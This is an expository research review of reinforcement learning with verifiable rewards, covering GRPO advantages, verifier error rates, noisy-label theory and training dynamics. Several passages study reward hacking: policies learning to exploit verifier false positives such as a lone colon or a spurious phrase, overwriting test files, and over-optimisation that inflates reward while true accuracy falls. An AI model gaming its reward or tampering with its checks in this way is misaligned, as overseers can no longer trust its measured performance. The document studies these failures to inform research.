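# Is imperfect verification a fundamental barrier to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

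## What verifiers do, how they err, and what a fundamental barrier would mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models by trial and error. A model answers the same question several times, a program called the verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make accepted answers more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name for replacing the learned reward model of earlier methods with a verifier. The approach became famous through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on rule-based checks raised the score of a precursor to that model from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition.

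Verifiers sometimes reject correct answers in unfamiliar notation and accept programs that later fail in use. Guo and colleagues had written that the success of pure reinforcement learning "depends on reliable reward signals". In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added errors to reliable checks and found little loss at error rates up to 15%. They wrote that imperfect verification "does not constitute a fundamental barrier to RLVR".

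Whether imperfect verification is a fundamental barrier affects how widely the method can be used. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he lists low noise in the check as one condition for verifiability. Competition mathematics with an answer key meets that condition well, much better than law, finance and medicine, where developers have begun to use language models as graders.

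### One training step with eight responses

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues divide a GRPO step into four stages: sample, score, normalise and update.

Suppose a question asks how long a journey takes, and the answer key has 180 minutes. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a probability distribution over responses, produces eight responses, of which two reach the right answer and six do not. The verifier extracts the final answer from each, compares it with the key and returns a reward of 1 or 0. (Many systems use this coarse scale to make the verifier harder to game, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, note; others reward a program for the fraction of tests it passes.)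 The eight rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}$$

Each correct response gets 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight numbers add up to zero because the algorithm only compares a response with the others in its group.

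The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage's size. Every token of a response, roughly every word, carries the same advantage, so when the update reinforces a response the verifier accepted, it reinforces the unsound steps along with the sound ones. Clipping limits the change by removing the incentive to shift a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. A KL penalty also limits it by lowering the objective as the policy moves away from a reference version of itself. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 for this penalty, while Guo and colleagues used 0.001 for the precursor of R1.

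Real runs do this for many questions at once. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems, using 32 questions per training step and eight responses to each. Guo and colleagues also used 32 questions per step, but sampled 16 responses to each and ran 10,400 steps.

A single wrong verdict changes all eight advantages because it shifts the group's mean and standard deviation. The verdict is a false positive if the verifier's tolerance is too generous and it accepts a wrong answer of 170 minutes. Rejecting a correct answer because it reads "3 hours" instead of "180 minutes" would be a false negative. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this equivalence as an example of what hand-written rules can miss.

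| Response | Faultless verifier | One false positive | One false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, "180 minutes" | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Correct, "3 hours" | +1.73 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, "170 minutes" | −0.58 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| Each of the five other wrong responses | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

The false positive gives the 170-minute response the same advantage as the correct ones and weakens their reinforcement by a quarter. The false negative pushes the model away from a correct response instead of towards it, while reinforcing the remaining correct response more strongly and penalising the six wrong ones less. The gap between the average advantage of correct responses and that of wrong ones roughly measures how strongly the step favours correctness. With a faultless verifier the gap is 2.31. The false positive cuts it to 1.72 and the false negative to 1.51, so the step still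 favours correct responses on average, but less strongly. The false negative narrows the gap more here because it affects half of the correct responses, whereas the false positive affects a sixth of the wrong ones.

A single verifier error has more effect when a group's responses are all wrong or all correct. When all eight are wrong, a faultless verifier gives each a reward of zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. One false positive in that group receives an advantage of 2.65, and no correct response is reinforced alongside it. When all eight are correct, one false negative receives −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes such large values to the division by the standard deviation, which enlarges advantages when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Dr. GRPO, a variant included in the survey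 of 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), drops the division. The lone false positive then gets 0.875, not much more than the 0.75 of a correct response in the original group, but it is still the only response reinforced for that question.

### Three families of verifier, and the answer key behind them

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare a response with. In mathematics, the usual verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer, using string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Plesner and colleagues give the example of a checker that accepts only identical strings. If the reference is $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, it rejects $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$, even though the two are equal.

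For code, the verifier runs the program against a set of tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes the typical fault as a program that passes every test but fails on inputs the tests omit. For example, a sorting function that drops repeated entries will pass if no test list contains a repeat. Proof checkers have a different limitation. The kernel of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but as Gupta and Joshi point out, this does not show that the statement expresses the intended problem.

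When no rule or test is adequate, developers use another language model as a judge. A judge can recognize that 3 hours is 180 minutes without a rule written for that case, and it can grade a legal memo against a list of criteria. It can also fail in ways that no answer-matching rule would. For example, Gupta and Joshi report judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

The fault in any of these verifiers can be in the check itself or in the answer key, meaning the reference answer or test suite that the check uses. If the key for the journey question wrongly has 200 minutes, the comparison works perfectly but the verifier rejects every correct response each time the question is used. If none of the eight responses ends in 200, they all get zero and the question is wasted. If the model tends to answer 200 by mistake, training reinforces that mistake. When the key is correct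 but the check is faulty, most correct responses pass and only those in an unusual form fail. Better matching software fixes a faulty check, but somebody has to find and correct a wrong key. The two faults are harder to tell apart for code, because a missing test is a gap in the key but looks like a lenient check.

Errors can also arise when software extracts the final answer from a long response, or when the policy can alter the verifier, for instance by overwriting the test files.

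Researchers measure true performance by the oracle reward, the reward that a faultless verifier would give, so they have to decide what counts as correct. If valid reasoning is part of the aim, then a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi observe. Even a perfect answer-matcher would then make errors.

### Error rates, and errors a policy can learn

The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Youden's index combines the two:

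$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often has J = 0 and carries no information, and one that accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones has a negative J. An error rate of 15% in both directions, the top of the range in which Plesner and colleagues found little loss, gives J = 0.70. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 30% of the right ones also has J = 0.70.

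In the group of eight, a false positive on one of the six wrong responses gives J = 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, while a false negative on one of the two correct responses gives J = 1 − 1/2 = 0.50. Rad and colleagues show that, when errors depend only on whether a response is correct, the expected gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table's numbers fit this formula: 0.83/0.484 = 1.72 and 0.50/0.331 = 1.51.

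J alone does not determine what share of accepted responses are wrong, because that also depends on how often the policy is right. A verifier with a false positive rate of 10% and no false negatives has a J of 0.90. When the policy is right 5% of the time, this verifier accepts 14.5% of responses, and about two thirds of those are wrong. When the policy is right 80% of the time, only about 2% of the responses it accepts are wrong.

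*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors, and much of the later evidence depends on this distinction. A random error depends on no property of the question or response other than whether the response is correct. Experimenters usually produce random errors by flipping a fixed share of verdicts at random. A systematic error depends on some other property of the question or response, so it recurs whenever that property does. The rejection of "3 hours" is a systematic error, as is every error caused by a wrong answer key.

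Random errors keep the same rates throughout training, but the rates of systematic errors can change because they are averages over the policy's current outputs. If the verifier wrongly rejects answers in hours, the policy can learn to answer in minutes, and the false negative rate drops towards zero without any change to the verifier. False positive rates can instead rise. For example, if a judge approves a lone colon and the policy produces one every few thousand responses, the colon gets a large positive advantage each time it appears on a hard question, so it becomes more frequent. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A trigger that the policy never produces has no effect, since GRPO learns only from sampled responses. An audit of the verifier before training may therefore find a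 near-zero rate for an error that later becomes dominant.

### Four readings of "fundamental barrier"

We can plot oracle reward against the amount of training, with one curve for a perfect verifier and one for an imperfect verifier. "Fundamental barrier" could mean at least four different claims about these curves.

1. The threshold reading: unless the verifier is nearly perfect, the policy learns nothing useful and the faulty curve stays close to flat.
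2. The ceiling reading: the faulty curve rises but levels off below the faultless one, and no amount of compute closes the gap.
3. The cost reading: the faulty curve reaches the same level, only later. This is a barrier in the weakest sense, though a large enough multiple of the cost will stop a project just as surely.
4. The over-optimisation reading: the faulty curve rises, turns and then falls as training pushes harder on the reward, while the verifier's own score keeps climbing.

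One successful run with a clearly faulty verifier is enough to refute the threshold reading as a general claim. The reasons Guo and colleagues give for their remark about reliable reward signals point to over-optimisation, though the remark may sound like the threshold reading. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because such models had proved exploitable in large-scale training. In the last stage of training R1, they used a reward model for human preferences only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, having found that more steps could lead the policy to exploit it.

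*Grounded Scaling* (2026) presents a theorem supporting the view that verifier errors limit final performance. It assumes a limit on how far the verifier's outcomes diverge from the true ones, and derives a possible shortfall that depends on this divergence and that further training does not remove. The bound covers the worst case, so a particular verifier may leave a much smaller gap or none. In experiments, Huang and colleagues found that a policy trained with answer-matching rules alone stayed about two points behind one whose verifier also used a language model, even with more training. Rad and colleagues give the clearest statement of the other view, that errors only slow training. Their analysis of random errors predicts that any verifier with J above zero leads to the same final accuracy, at a speed that depends on the noise.

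The simplest account of over-optimisation is that the reward counts every response the verifier accepts, including errors. Moya and colleagues split accepted responses into correct ones and errors, and the average reward is the sum of their shares of all responses. If correct responses fall from 45% to 30% of the total while accepted errors grow from 5% to 50%, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and the run looks successful to anyone watching only the reward.

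More than one reading can be true of the same method. On a single arithmetic task, Egashira and colleagues produced delay, plateau and collapse by changing the kind of error, and these outcomes correspond respectively to the cost, ceiling and over-optimisation readings. Evidence against one reading may therefore not count against the others. The 15% finding of Plesner and colleagues is evidence against the threshold reading, because policies learned nearly as well with a verifier that was far from perfect (J = 0.70). It is weak evidence about a ceiling, because a shortfall of up to two points could be a permanent gap, a delay or chance. It cannot test over-optimisation, because the experimenters drew the errors afresh at random, so the policy had no trigger to learn. The headline figure is also a peak score, which cannot show a later fall, although the paper reports final scores as well.

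*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the cost reading directly. It trained two small models under random errors and found that generating more responses per question brought sharply diminishing returns and didn't close the gap to clean training. This counts against the idea that more compute can simply make up for a noisy verifier. It doesn't prove a ceiling, because compute can also be used in other ways, such as training for more steps, and no finite experiment covers every budget. The result also doesn't bear on exploitable errors. An experiment in which a planted trigger makes a policy collapse proves that over-optimisation can happen, but it doesn't show how often verifiers in use contain such triggers. It doesn't support the threshold reading either, because the same policy may learn well from a verifier that makes many more errors at random.

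## What the theory of learning from noisy labels allows and forbids

The distinction between random and systematic errors is older than RLVR. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied a simpler problem, in which a program learns to sort examples into two classes when some of its training labels are wrong. A verifier also gives each response one of two labels, so these results may suggest limits on RLVR. Depending on how the errors arise, learning can succeed with almost 50% of the labels wrong or fail with less than 5% wrong.

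### Random flips

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) describes a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers. For a while, the official searches every traveller and labels each one as a smuggler or not. Some labels are wrong, because the official misses contraband or finds contraband that somebody hid in an innocent traveller's bag. In the paper's model, each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of everything else. The official then chooses the rule, based on visible attributes, that disagrees with the fewest labels.

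With enough records, this works for any η below one half. Suppose a rule is wrong about a share $d$ of travellers. It disagrees with a record when the rule is wrong and the record right, or when the rule is right and the record wrong:

$$\text{disagreement} = d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,d$$

Because the multiplier $1-2\eta$ is positive, a rule with a lower true error always has a lower expected disagreement with the records. At η = 30%, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the records and a rule with a true error of 20% disagrees with 38%. The noise shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 8.

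It takes more examples to detect a smaller gap. For $N$ candidate rules, a target error ε and a permitted failure probability δ, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a sufficient sample size:

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

At noise rate η, the formula gives a sample $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as large as at η = 0. The factor is 1.56 at 10% noise, 6.25 at 30% and 100 at 45%. Angluin and Laird's official accepts a 20% error and wants 98% confidence. For a choice among 1,000 rules, 900 travellers are enough at 10% noise, about 3,600 at 30% and about 57,600 at 45%. With perfect records, 55 would be enough, because the official could discard a rule at its first mistake. The figures for noisy records are upper bounds on the number needed, and Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had already found a tighter one.

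When both error rates equal η, $1-2\eta$ is Youden's index, $J$, so the factor is $1/J^2$. At the 15% noise rate in Plesner and colleagues' work, it is about two. The factor is finite whenever $J$ is above zero, so noise increases the data needed without preventing learning, but it grows without limit as $J$ approaches zero.

The theorem concerns the information in a sample, not the computation needed to extract it. Angluin and Laird also prove that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-complete, even when every rule is a simple list of required attributes. They avoid this problem by using a different, efficient method for a class that includes those rules. Training a neural network by gradient steps has no such guarantee, so the theorem does not ensure that training will find the best policy, even when the noise is purely random.

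### Unequal error rates and the corrected reward

Verifiers seldom reject correct answers exactly as often as they accept wrong ones. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) give each class its own flip rate and require only that the two rates sum to less than one, which is the condition J > 0. Diochnos points out that one rate may then exceed one half. A verifier that rejects 60% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.3 and is still informative.

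Natarajan and colleagues modify the loss function so that its average over the noisy labels equals its value on the true label. The same step works for a reward of 0 or 1. Let $\rho_0$ be the false positive rate, $\rho_1$ the false negative rate, $R$ the oracle reward and $\tilde{R}$ the verifier's reward. A correct response earns $1-\rho_1$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho_0$. A single line covers both cases:

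$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R] = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)R = \rho_0 + J R$$

Solving for $R$ gives a corrected reward whose average is the oracle reward:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R}-\rho_0}{J}$$

Cai and colleagues apply this correction to RLVR and test it with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, so J = 0.7. An accepted response receives a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and a rejected one receives −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. A wrong response passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

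The correction makes the reward noisier because its two possible values now lie 1.43 apart instead of 1, which doubles the variance. At J = 0.1 they would lie 10 apart. In the error bound of Natarajan and colleagues, the factor 1/J multiplies a term that shrinks as the sample grows, so more data can offset it. On one synthetic dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

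The formula adds no information about any single response. It shifts and rescales the reward, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes unless the developer bypasses that normalisation. The formula also uses the same two error rates for every response. If some wrong responses contain a phrase that always makes the verifier accept them, they earn 1.286 every time under the correction above, while correct responses average 1.

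### Errors that depend on the example

Some examples are harder to label than others. In the Massart model, each example has its own probability of being mislabeled. An adversary may choose these probabilities, but each must stay below a cap smaller than one half. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) places this model between uniform random noise and a model in which an adversary may flip any small constant fraction of the labels.

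Every label in the Massart model is more likely to be right than wrong, so enough data reveals the true rule. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove a general version of this result. If the noise depends only on the example, any method that approaches the best possible classifier on the noisy data also approaches the best possible classifier on clean data.

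The noise rate must stay below one half for each example, not just on average, as Angluin and Laird show with two examples that both belong to the positive class. The first makes up 10% of the data and has its label flipped 60% of the time. The second makes up the other 90% and has its label flipped 48% of the time. The average noise rate is 49.2%, so the true rule, which calls both examples positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that wrongly calls the first example negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements becomes more likely to choose the wrong one as it gets more data.

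A verifier with a high overall J can therefore still have a zero or negative J on some questions, such as those with a wrong answer key. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) accordingly requires the two error rates to sum to less than one at every instance. When noise depends on both the example and its true label, some damage can be permanent. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) prove a lower bound on the excess error that is proportional to the average noise rate, and conclude that noisy samples are not enough without clean ones or strong assumptions about the data. This result is a classification counterpart of the ceiling reading.

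Massart noise can also make learning computationally hard even when the data contain enough information. The standard test case is the halfspace, a rule that separates two classes with a flat boundary. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) notes that a number of examples proportional to the dimension is enough in principle. But the first efficient algorithm, from *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019), guarantees only that disagreement with the noisy labels stays close to the cap. With a cap of 30%, it guarantees disagreement of no more than about 30%, even if most examples have clean labels.

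*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) gives evidence that this difficulty is inherent, under a cryptographic assumption widely believed at the time. But the difficulty depends on the geometry of the data. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) finds that learning with Massart noise is no harder than learning with random noise when a margin separates the classes.

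### Errors that an adversary places

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider the worst case. With probability η, an adversary who knows the true rule and the learner's state replaces an example and its label with anything it chooses. No algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1+ε), however much data or computing power it has. For a target error of 5%, the limit on η is 4.76%.

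Diochnos gives a short version of the proof. Suppose two candidate rules agree on an example $u$ and disagree on an example $v$, which makes up 5% of the data. Whenever the adversary gets a chance, it inserts $v$ with the wrong label. At η = 4.76%, correctly labeled copies of $v$ make up 0.9524 × 5% = 4.76% of the sample, and mislabeled copies make up the same share. The learner sees the same data whichever rule is true, so it can only guess, and a wrong guess gives it a 5% error rate.

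Whether label errors are malicious matters less than whether they can be concentrated on particular examples. Diochnos presents a result by Sloan in which chance selects the examples and the adversary can change only their labels. A learner can then tolerate any error rate below one half with the same sample size as for random flips, because leaving a label correct can only help the true rule. If the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt, far fewer errors are enough to make the learner miss its target. In another of Diochnos's examples, the adversary picks a region that holds slightly more than a fraction ε of the data, where ε is the target error rate, and flips just over half of the region's labels. A learner that minimises disagreements then gets the whole region wrong. For a target error rate of 5%, the adversary needs to flip little more than 2.5% of all labels.

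| Noise model | What a wrong label depends on | What a learner can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance alone | Any rate below 1/2, with data growing as 1/(1−2η)² |
| Class-conditional | The true class | Any two rates that sum to less than 1 |
| Massart | The example, with a cap on its flip rate | Any cap below 1/2 given enough data, though the computation may be infeasible |
| Chosen labels | An adversary's choice of examples to mislabel | In Diochnos's example, less than about ε/2 |
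| Malicious | An adversary who replaces whole examples at random moments | Less than ε/(1+ε) |

A verifier's errors can be concentrated even without an adversary, for example when an answer key is wrong or a judge approves a stock phrase. Concentrated errors at an overall rate of 3% could therefore do more harm than random errors at a rate of 30%.

### From a classifier to a policy

These results apply to RLVR if we treat a question together with one response as an example, and the verdict as its label. When errors are random, the central argument carries over completely. A policy that is right with probability $p$ has an acceptance rate of $\rho_0 + Jp$, which is Angluin and Laird's formula in another form. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones, a policy that is right 30% of the time passes 31% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time passes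 52%. The formula holds for whatever responses the policy produces, because the error rates depend only on correctness. A more accurate policy therefore always has a higher expected reward, and training cannot raise the expected reward in any other way.

The factor $1/J^2$ for how much more data is needed applies less well here, because it assumes independent errors. A deterministic verifier gives identical responses the same verdict. A wrong answer key affects every verdict on its question, so sampling more responses to that question will not average the error away.

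The largest difference between this theory and RLVR is how the examples are chosen. Angluin and Laird say their noise model suits settings where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, noisy one labels them. In RLVR the policy selects the examples, and the labels change the policy. Diochnos calls the assumption that training and later use share one distribution "usually crucial" for rigorous results. Kearns and Li explain that under this assumption a learner can ignore examples that are extremely unlikely in training, since they contribute almost nothing to its error afterwards. This reasoning fails in RLVR because training can make a rare response common, such as the lone colon that the judge approves.

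Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but accepts every wrong response that contains a certain phrase. At first, one wrong response in a thousand contains the phrase. The false positive rate is 5.1% and J is 0.85, so the verifier would look good in an audit. If training spreads the phrase to half of the wrong responses, the false positive rate rises to 52.5% and J drops to 0.375. If every wrong response contains it, J is −0.10. The reward favors this shift because a wrong response with the phrase always passes, while a correct response passes only 90% of the time. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that spurious phrases can raise false positives in this way, which violates their derivation's assumption of constant error rates.

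A classifier also keeps receiving every kind of example at the same rate, so later labels can make up for early errors, but a policy receives verdicts only on the solutions it samples. If a few wrong verdicts make it abandon a good method, it gets no more verdicts on that method. Even random errors could therefore have a lasting effect on a finite run, although the best policy still has the highest expected reward.

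A policy can also benefit from control over its training data. It needs only one way to answer each question that is both correct and accepted by the verifier, whereas a classifier has to label the whole distribution correctly. If a verifier rejects correct answers given in hours, the policy can switch to minutes. A classifier trained on the same labels could not learn that those answers are correct without outside knowledge, however much data it had, because all of them would be labeled incorrect.

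Kearns and Li's limit does not set the accuracy a verifier needs. A 5% error target does not require a verifier that errs less than 4.76% of the time, because the limit assumes an adversary that adapts to the learner, and a fixed verifier does not adapt. A verifier that meets the limit can still be unsafe, because the limit also assumes that the error rate holds throughout training. A verifier should be judged by how often it accepts the wrong responses a policy could come to produce, and by whether those responses are easier to reach than correct ones.

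## Theory of policy optimisation when reward errors are random

When errors are random, the acceptance rate of $\rho_0 + Jp$ given above also holds on average over all questions, so a policy π has the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde{R}] = \rho_0 + J\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$$

This line slopes upward whenever J is above zero, so the errors don't change the ranking of policies. Differentiating both sides removes the constant $\rho_0$ and leaves the gradient of the oracle reward multiplied by J. At J = 0.70, the average update points in the same direction as it would under the oracle reward but is 70% as long.

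The identity assumes the same error rates on every question. If the rates differ but J is positive on every question, a policy that answers everything correctly remains the best. A real model, however, often improves on some questions while getting worse on others, and the average reward then weights each change in accuracy by that question's J. Suppose J is 0.9 on algebra questions and 0.3 on an equal number of geometry questions. An update that gains 10 points of accuracy in algebra and loses 20 in geometry lowers average accuracy by 5 points but raises the average reward by 1.5 points.

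### The earlier reinforcement-learning version

Wang, Liu and Li (2018) developed this theory in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, before the term RLVR existed. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix, which lists the probability that each true reward is observed as each possible reward. They use the matrix to construct a surrogate reward whose average equals the true reward. When there are only two reward values, this is the correction Natarajan and colleagues had derived for noisy labels.

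Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation, still converges to the optimal policy when it learns from the surrogate. For a related version of the algorithm, the upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of $1/\det(C)^2$, where C is the confusion matrix. With two reward values, the determinant is J, so the factor is $1/J^2$. On five Atari games, the surrogate improved the average score of the PPO training algorithm by 84.6% with 10% errors and by 80.8% with 30% errors.

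With more than two reward values, the straight-line relation between the true reward and the average observed reward can fail. Suppose a code verifier gives 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how many tests a program passes. Random crashes in the final test turn 60% of full scores into zeros, while half-finished programs never reach that test. A complete program then averages 0.4 and a half-finished one 0.5, so training on the raw reward favours half-finished programs. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards and points out that such errors can change the optimal policy. The surrogate reward still works in this example, by giving 2.5 for every full score that survives, but only if the developer knows the crash rate. An all-or-nothing reward avoids the problem even when the crash rate is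 unknown.

### The path that GRPO takes

The straight line identifies the best policy but doesn't show whether or how soon training reaches it. Rad and colleagues model the path that training takes under GRPO. Their simplest version has one question and two kinds of response, correct and wrong. The probability of a wrong response is $w = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where the logit $z$ is the only adjustable number.

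Let $q$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts. The standard deviation of the rewards is then $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. An accepted response has an advantage of $(1-q)/\sigma$ and a rejected one has $-q/\sigma$, a difference of $1/\sigma$. The verifier's acceptance rate is $J$ higher for correct responses than for wrong ones, so the expected advantage of a correct response is $J/\sigma$ higher.

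The update changes $z$ in proportion to this gap and to $w(1-w)$, which is largest when the policy produces both kinds of response equally often. The change in $z$ then moves $w$ by another factor of $w(1-w)$, because a policy that is almost certain of its answer barely reacts to a small change in its logit. Together these give

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[w(1-w)]^2, \qquad q = (1-\rho_1) - Jw$$

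where $t$ counts training steps and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For example, take a policy that is right 30% of the time. With a faultless verifier, σ is 0.458 and $w$ falls at a rate of 0.096η. With both error rates at 25%, J is 0.5, σ is 0.490 and the rate is 0.045η, a little less than half.

Every factor except J is positive when $w$ is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. From any starting point between 0 and 1, the share of wrong responses falls towards zero if J is positive and rises towards one if J is negative. At J = 0 the average change is zero, and the policy changes only because each group is a random sample. In training runs by Rad and colleagues with deliberately added errors, the direction also changed around J = 0.

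A fuller version divides correct and wrong responses into recurring solution methods. How fast $w$ falls then depends on how concentrated the correct responses are in a few methods, and likewise the wrong ones. With ten equally common correct methods and ten equally common wrong ones, $w$ initially falls a tenth as fast as with one of each. The correct method that was most common at the start gradually replaces the others, even under a faultless verifier. Random errors slow this down but don't change which method becomes dominant.

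The model leaves out several features of real training:

- It assumes that the policy already produces some correct responses. If $w$ starts at exactly 1, it stays there whatever the verifier does.
- It assumes small steps and freshly sampled responses. Under these conditions, Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect on the path.
- The basic equation has no KL penalty.
- The error rates stay constant. The equation still gives the direction at each moment if they drift, but the direction reverses if J falls below zero.
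- Each question has its own $w$, as if the model learned it in isolation. A real network uses the same weights for every question.

### How far "rate, not fate" holds

Rad and colleagues call their result "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is above zero, noise affects only the speed of learning. They estimate that noise slows learning by a factor of about 1/J, so J = 0.5 would double the number of steps. This estimate ignores σ, which also differs between the noisy and noise-free runs.

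The difference matters most at high accuracy. When $w$ is small, $[w(1-w)]^2$ is close to $w^2$. If the verifier makes false negatives, σ settles at $\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\rho_1(1-\rho_1)}$ because the verifier keeps rejecting some correct responses. The speed is then proportional to $w^2$, and the error falls as 1/t. Without false negatives, σ shrinks along with $w$. Dividing by a smaller σ enlarges the advantages, so the speed is proportional to $w^{3/2}$ and the error falls as $1/t^2$:

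$$w \approx \frac{\sigma_0}{\eta J t} \;\text{ with false negatives}, \qquad w \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J t^2} \;\text{ without them}$$

When both error rates are 25%, the first formula gives $t = 0.866/(\eta w)$. For a faultless verifier, the second gives $t = 2/(\eta\sqrt{w})$. With the noisy verifier, reaching a 1% error takes $86.6/\eta$ steps instead of $20/\eta$, or 4.3 times as many, and reaching 0.1% takes 13.7 times as many.

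These approximations ignore the early part of the run, but solving the full equation from a start of 30% accuracy gives similar results:

| Accuracy reached | Steps with a faultless verifier (units of 1/η) | Steps with both error rates at 25% (units of 1/η) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 7.1 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 21.4 | 99.8 | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 64.9 | 885 | 13.6 |

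The 1/J rule is therefore accurate up to about 90% accuracy but far underestimates the steps needed beyond that. On this model, reaching 99.9% accuracy on the training questions would take nearly 14 times the usual number of steps. That is a barrier if the term covers slower training, even though training eventually reaches the same result.

However, the steep rise in the table depends on large groups, because the σ in the equation is the standard deviation over an unlimited number of responses. When 1% of responses are wrong, a faultless verifier in this model gives each wrong response an advantage of −9.95. In a real group of eight, a lone wrong response gets −2.65, and most groups contain no wrong response. If we average over groups of eight, the error in the run with the faultless verifier also falls as 1/t, and the slowdown levels off at about 2.6. With groups of 64, it levels off at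 about 7. Rad and colleagues treat small groups as a source of random fluctuation around the path, so they miss the effect of small groups on the path itself.

This result also weakens their suggestion that extra compute can make up for noise. At high accuracy, larger groups speed up the noise-free run much more than the noisy one. In the compute-scaling test described earlier, sampling more responses did not close the gap, although in the model more training steps would.

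At the same J, learning speed also depends on the type of error, because false positives and false negatives affect σ differently. False negatives alone slow learning less than false positives alone when accuracy is below 50%, and more when it is above. A verifier that rejects most correct responses makes rewards rare on a hard question, and the normalisation then enlarges the advantage of each response that does pass. In groups of eight, at 13% accuracy and J = 0.3, a policy learns about 25% faster with false negatives alone than with false positives alone. Rad and colleagues' own runs, which started near that accuracy, also learned faster with false negatives. They attribute the difference to the late 1/t and 1/t² behaviour, but that would favour false positives.

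### How a KL penalty turns a delay into a ceiling

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a KL penalty of weight β, GRPO settles at a strictly lower accuracy under random errors than under a clean reward, however long training runs. Rad and colleagues, whose "rate, not fate" result leaves out this penalty, reach a similar conclusion when they add it to their equation. In both analyses, accuracy stays below 100% but still ends above its starting level when J is positive.

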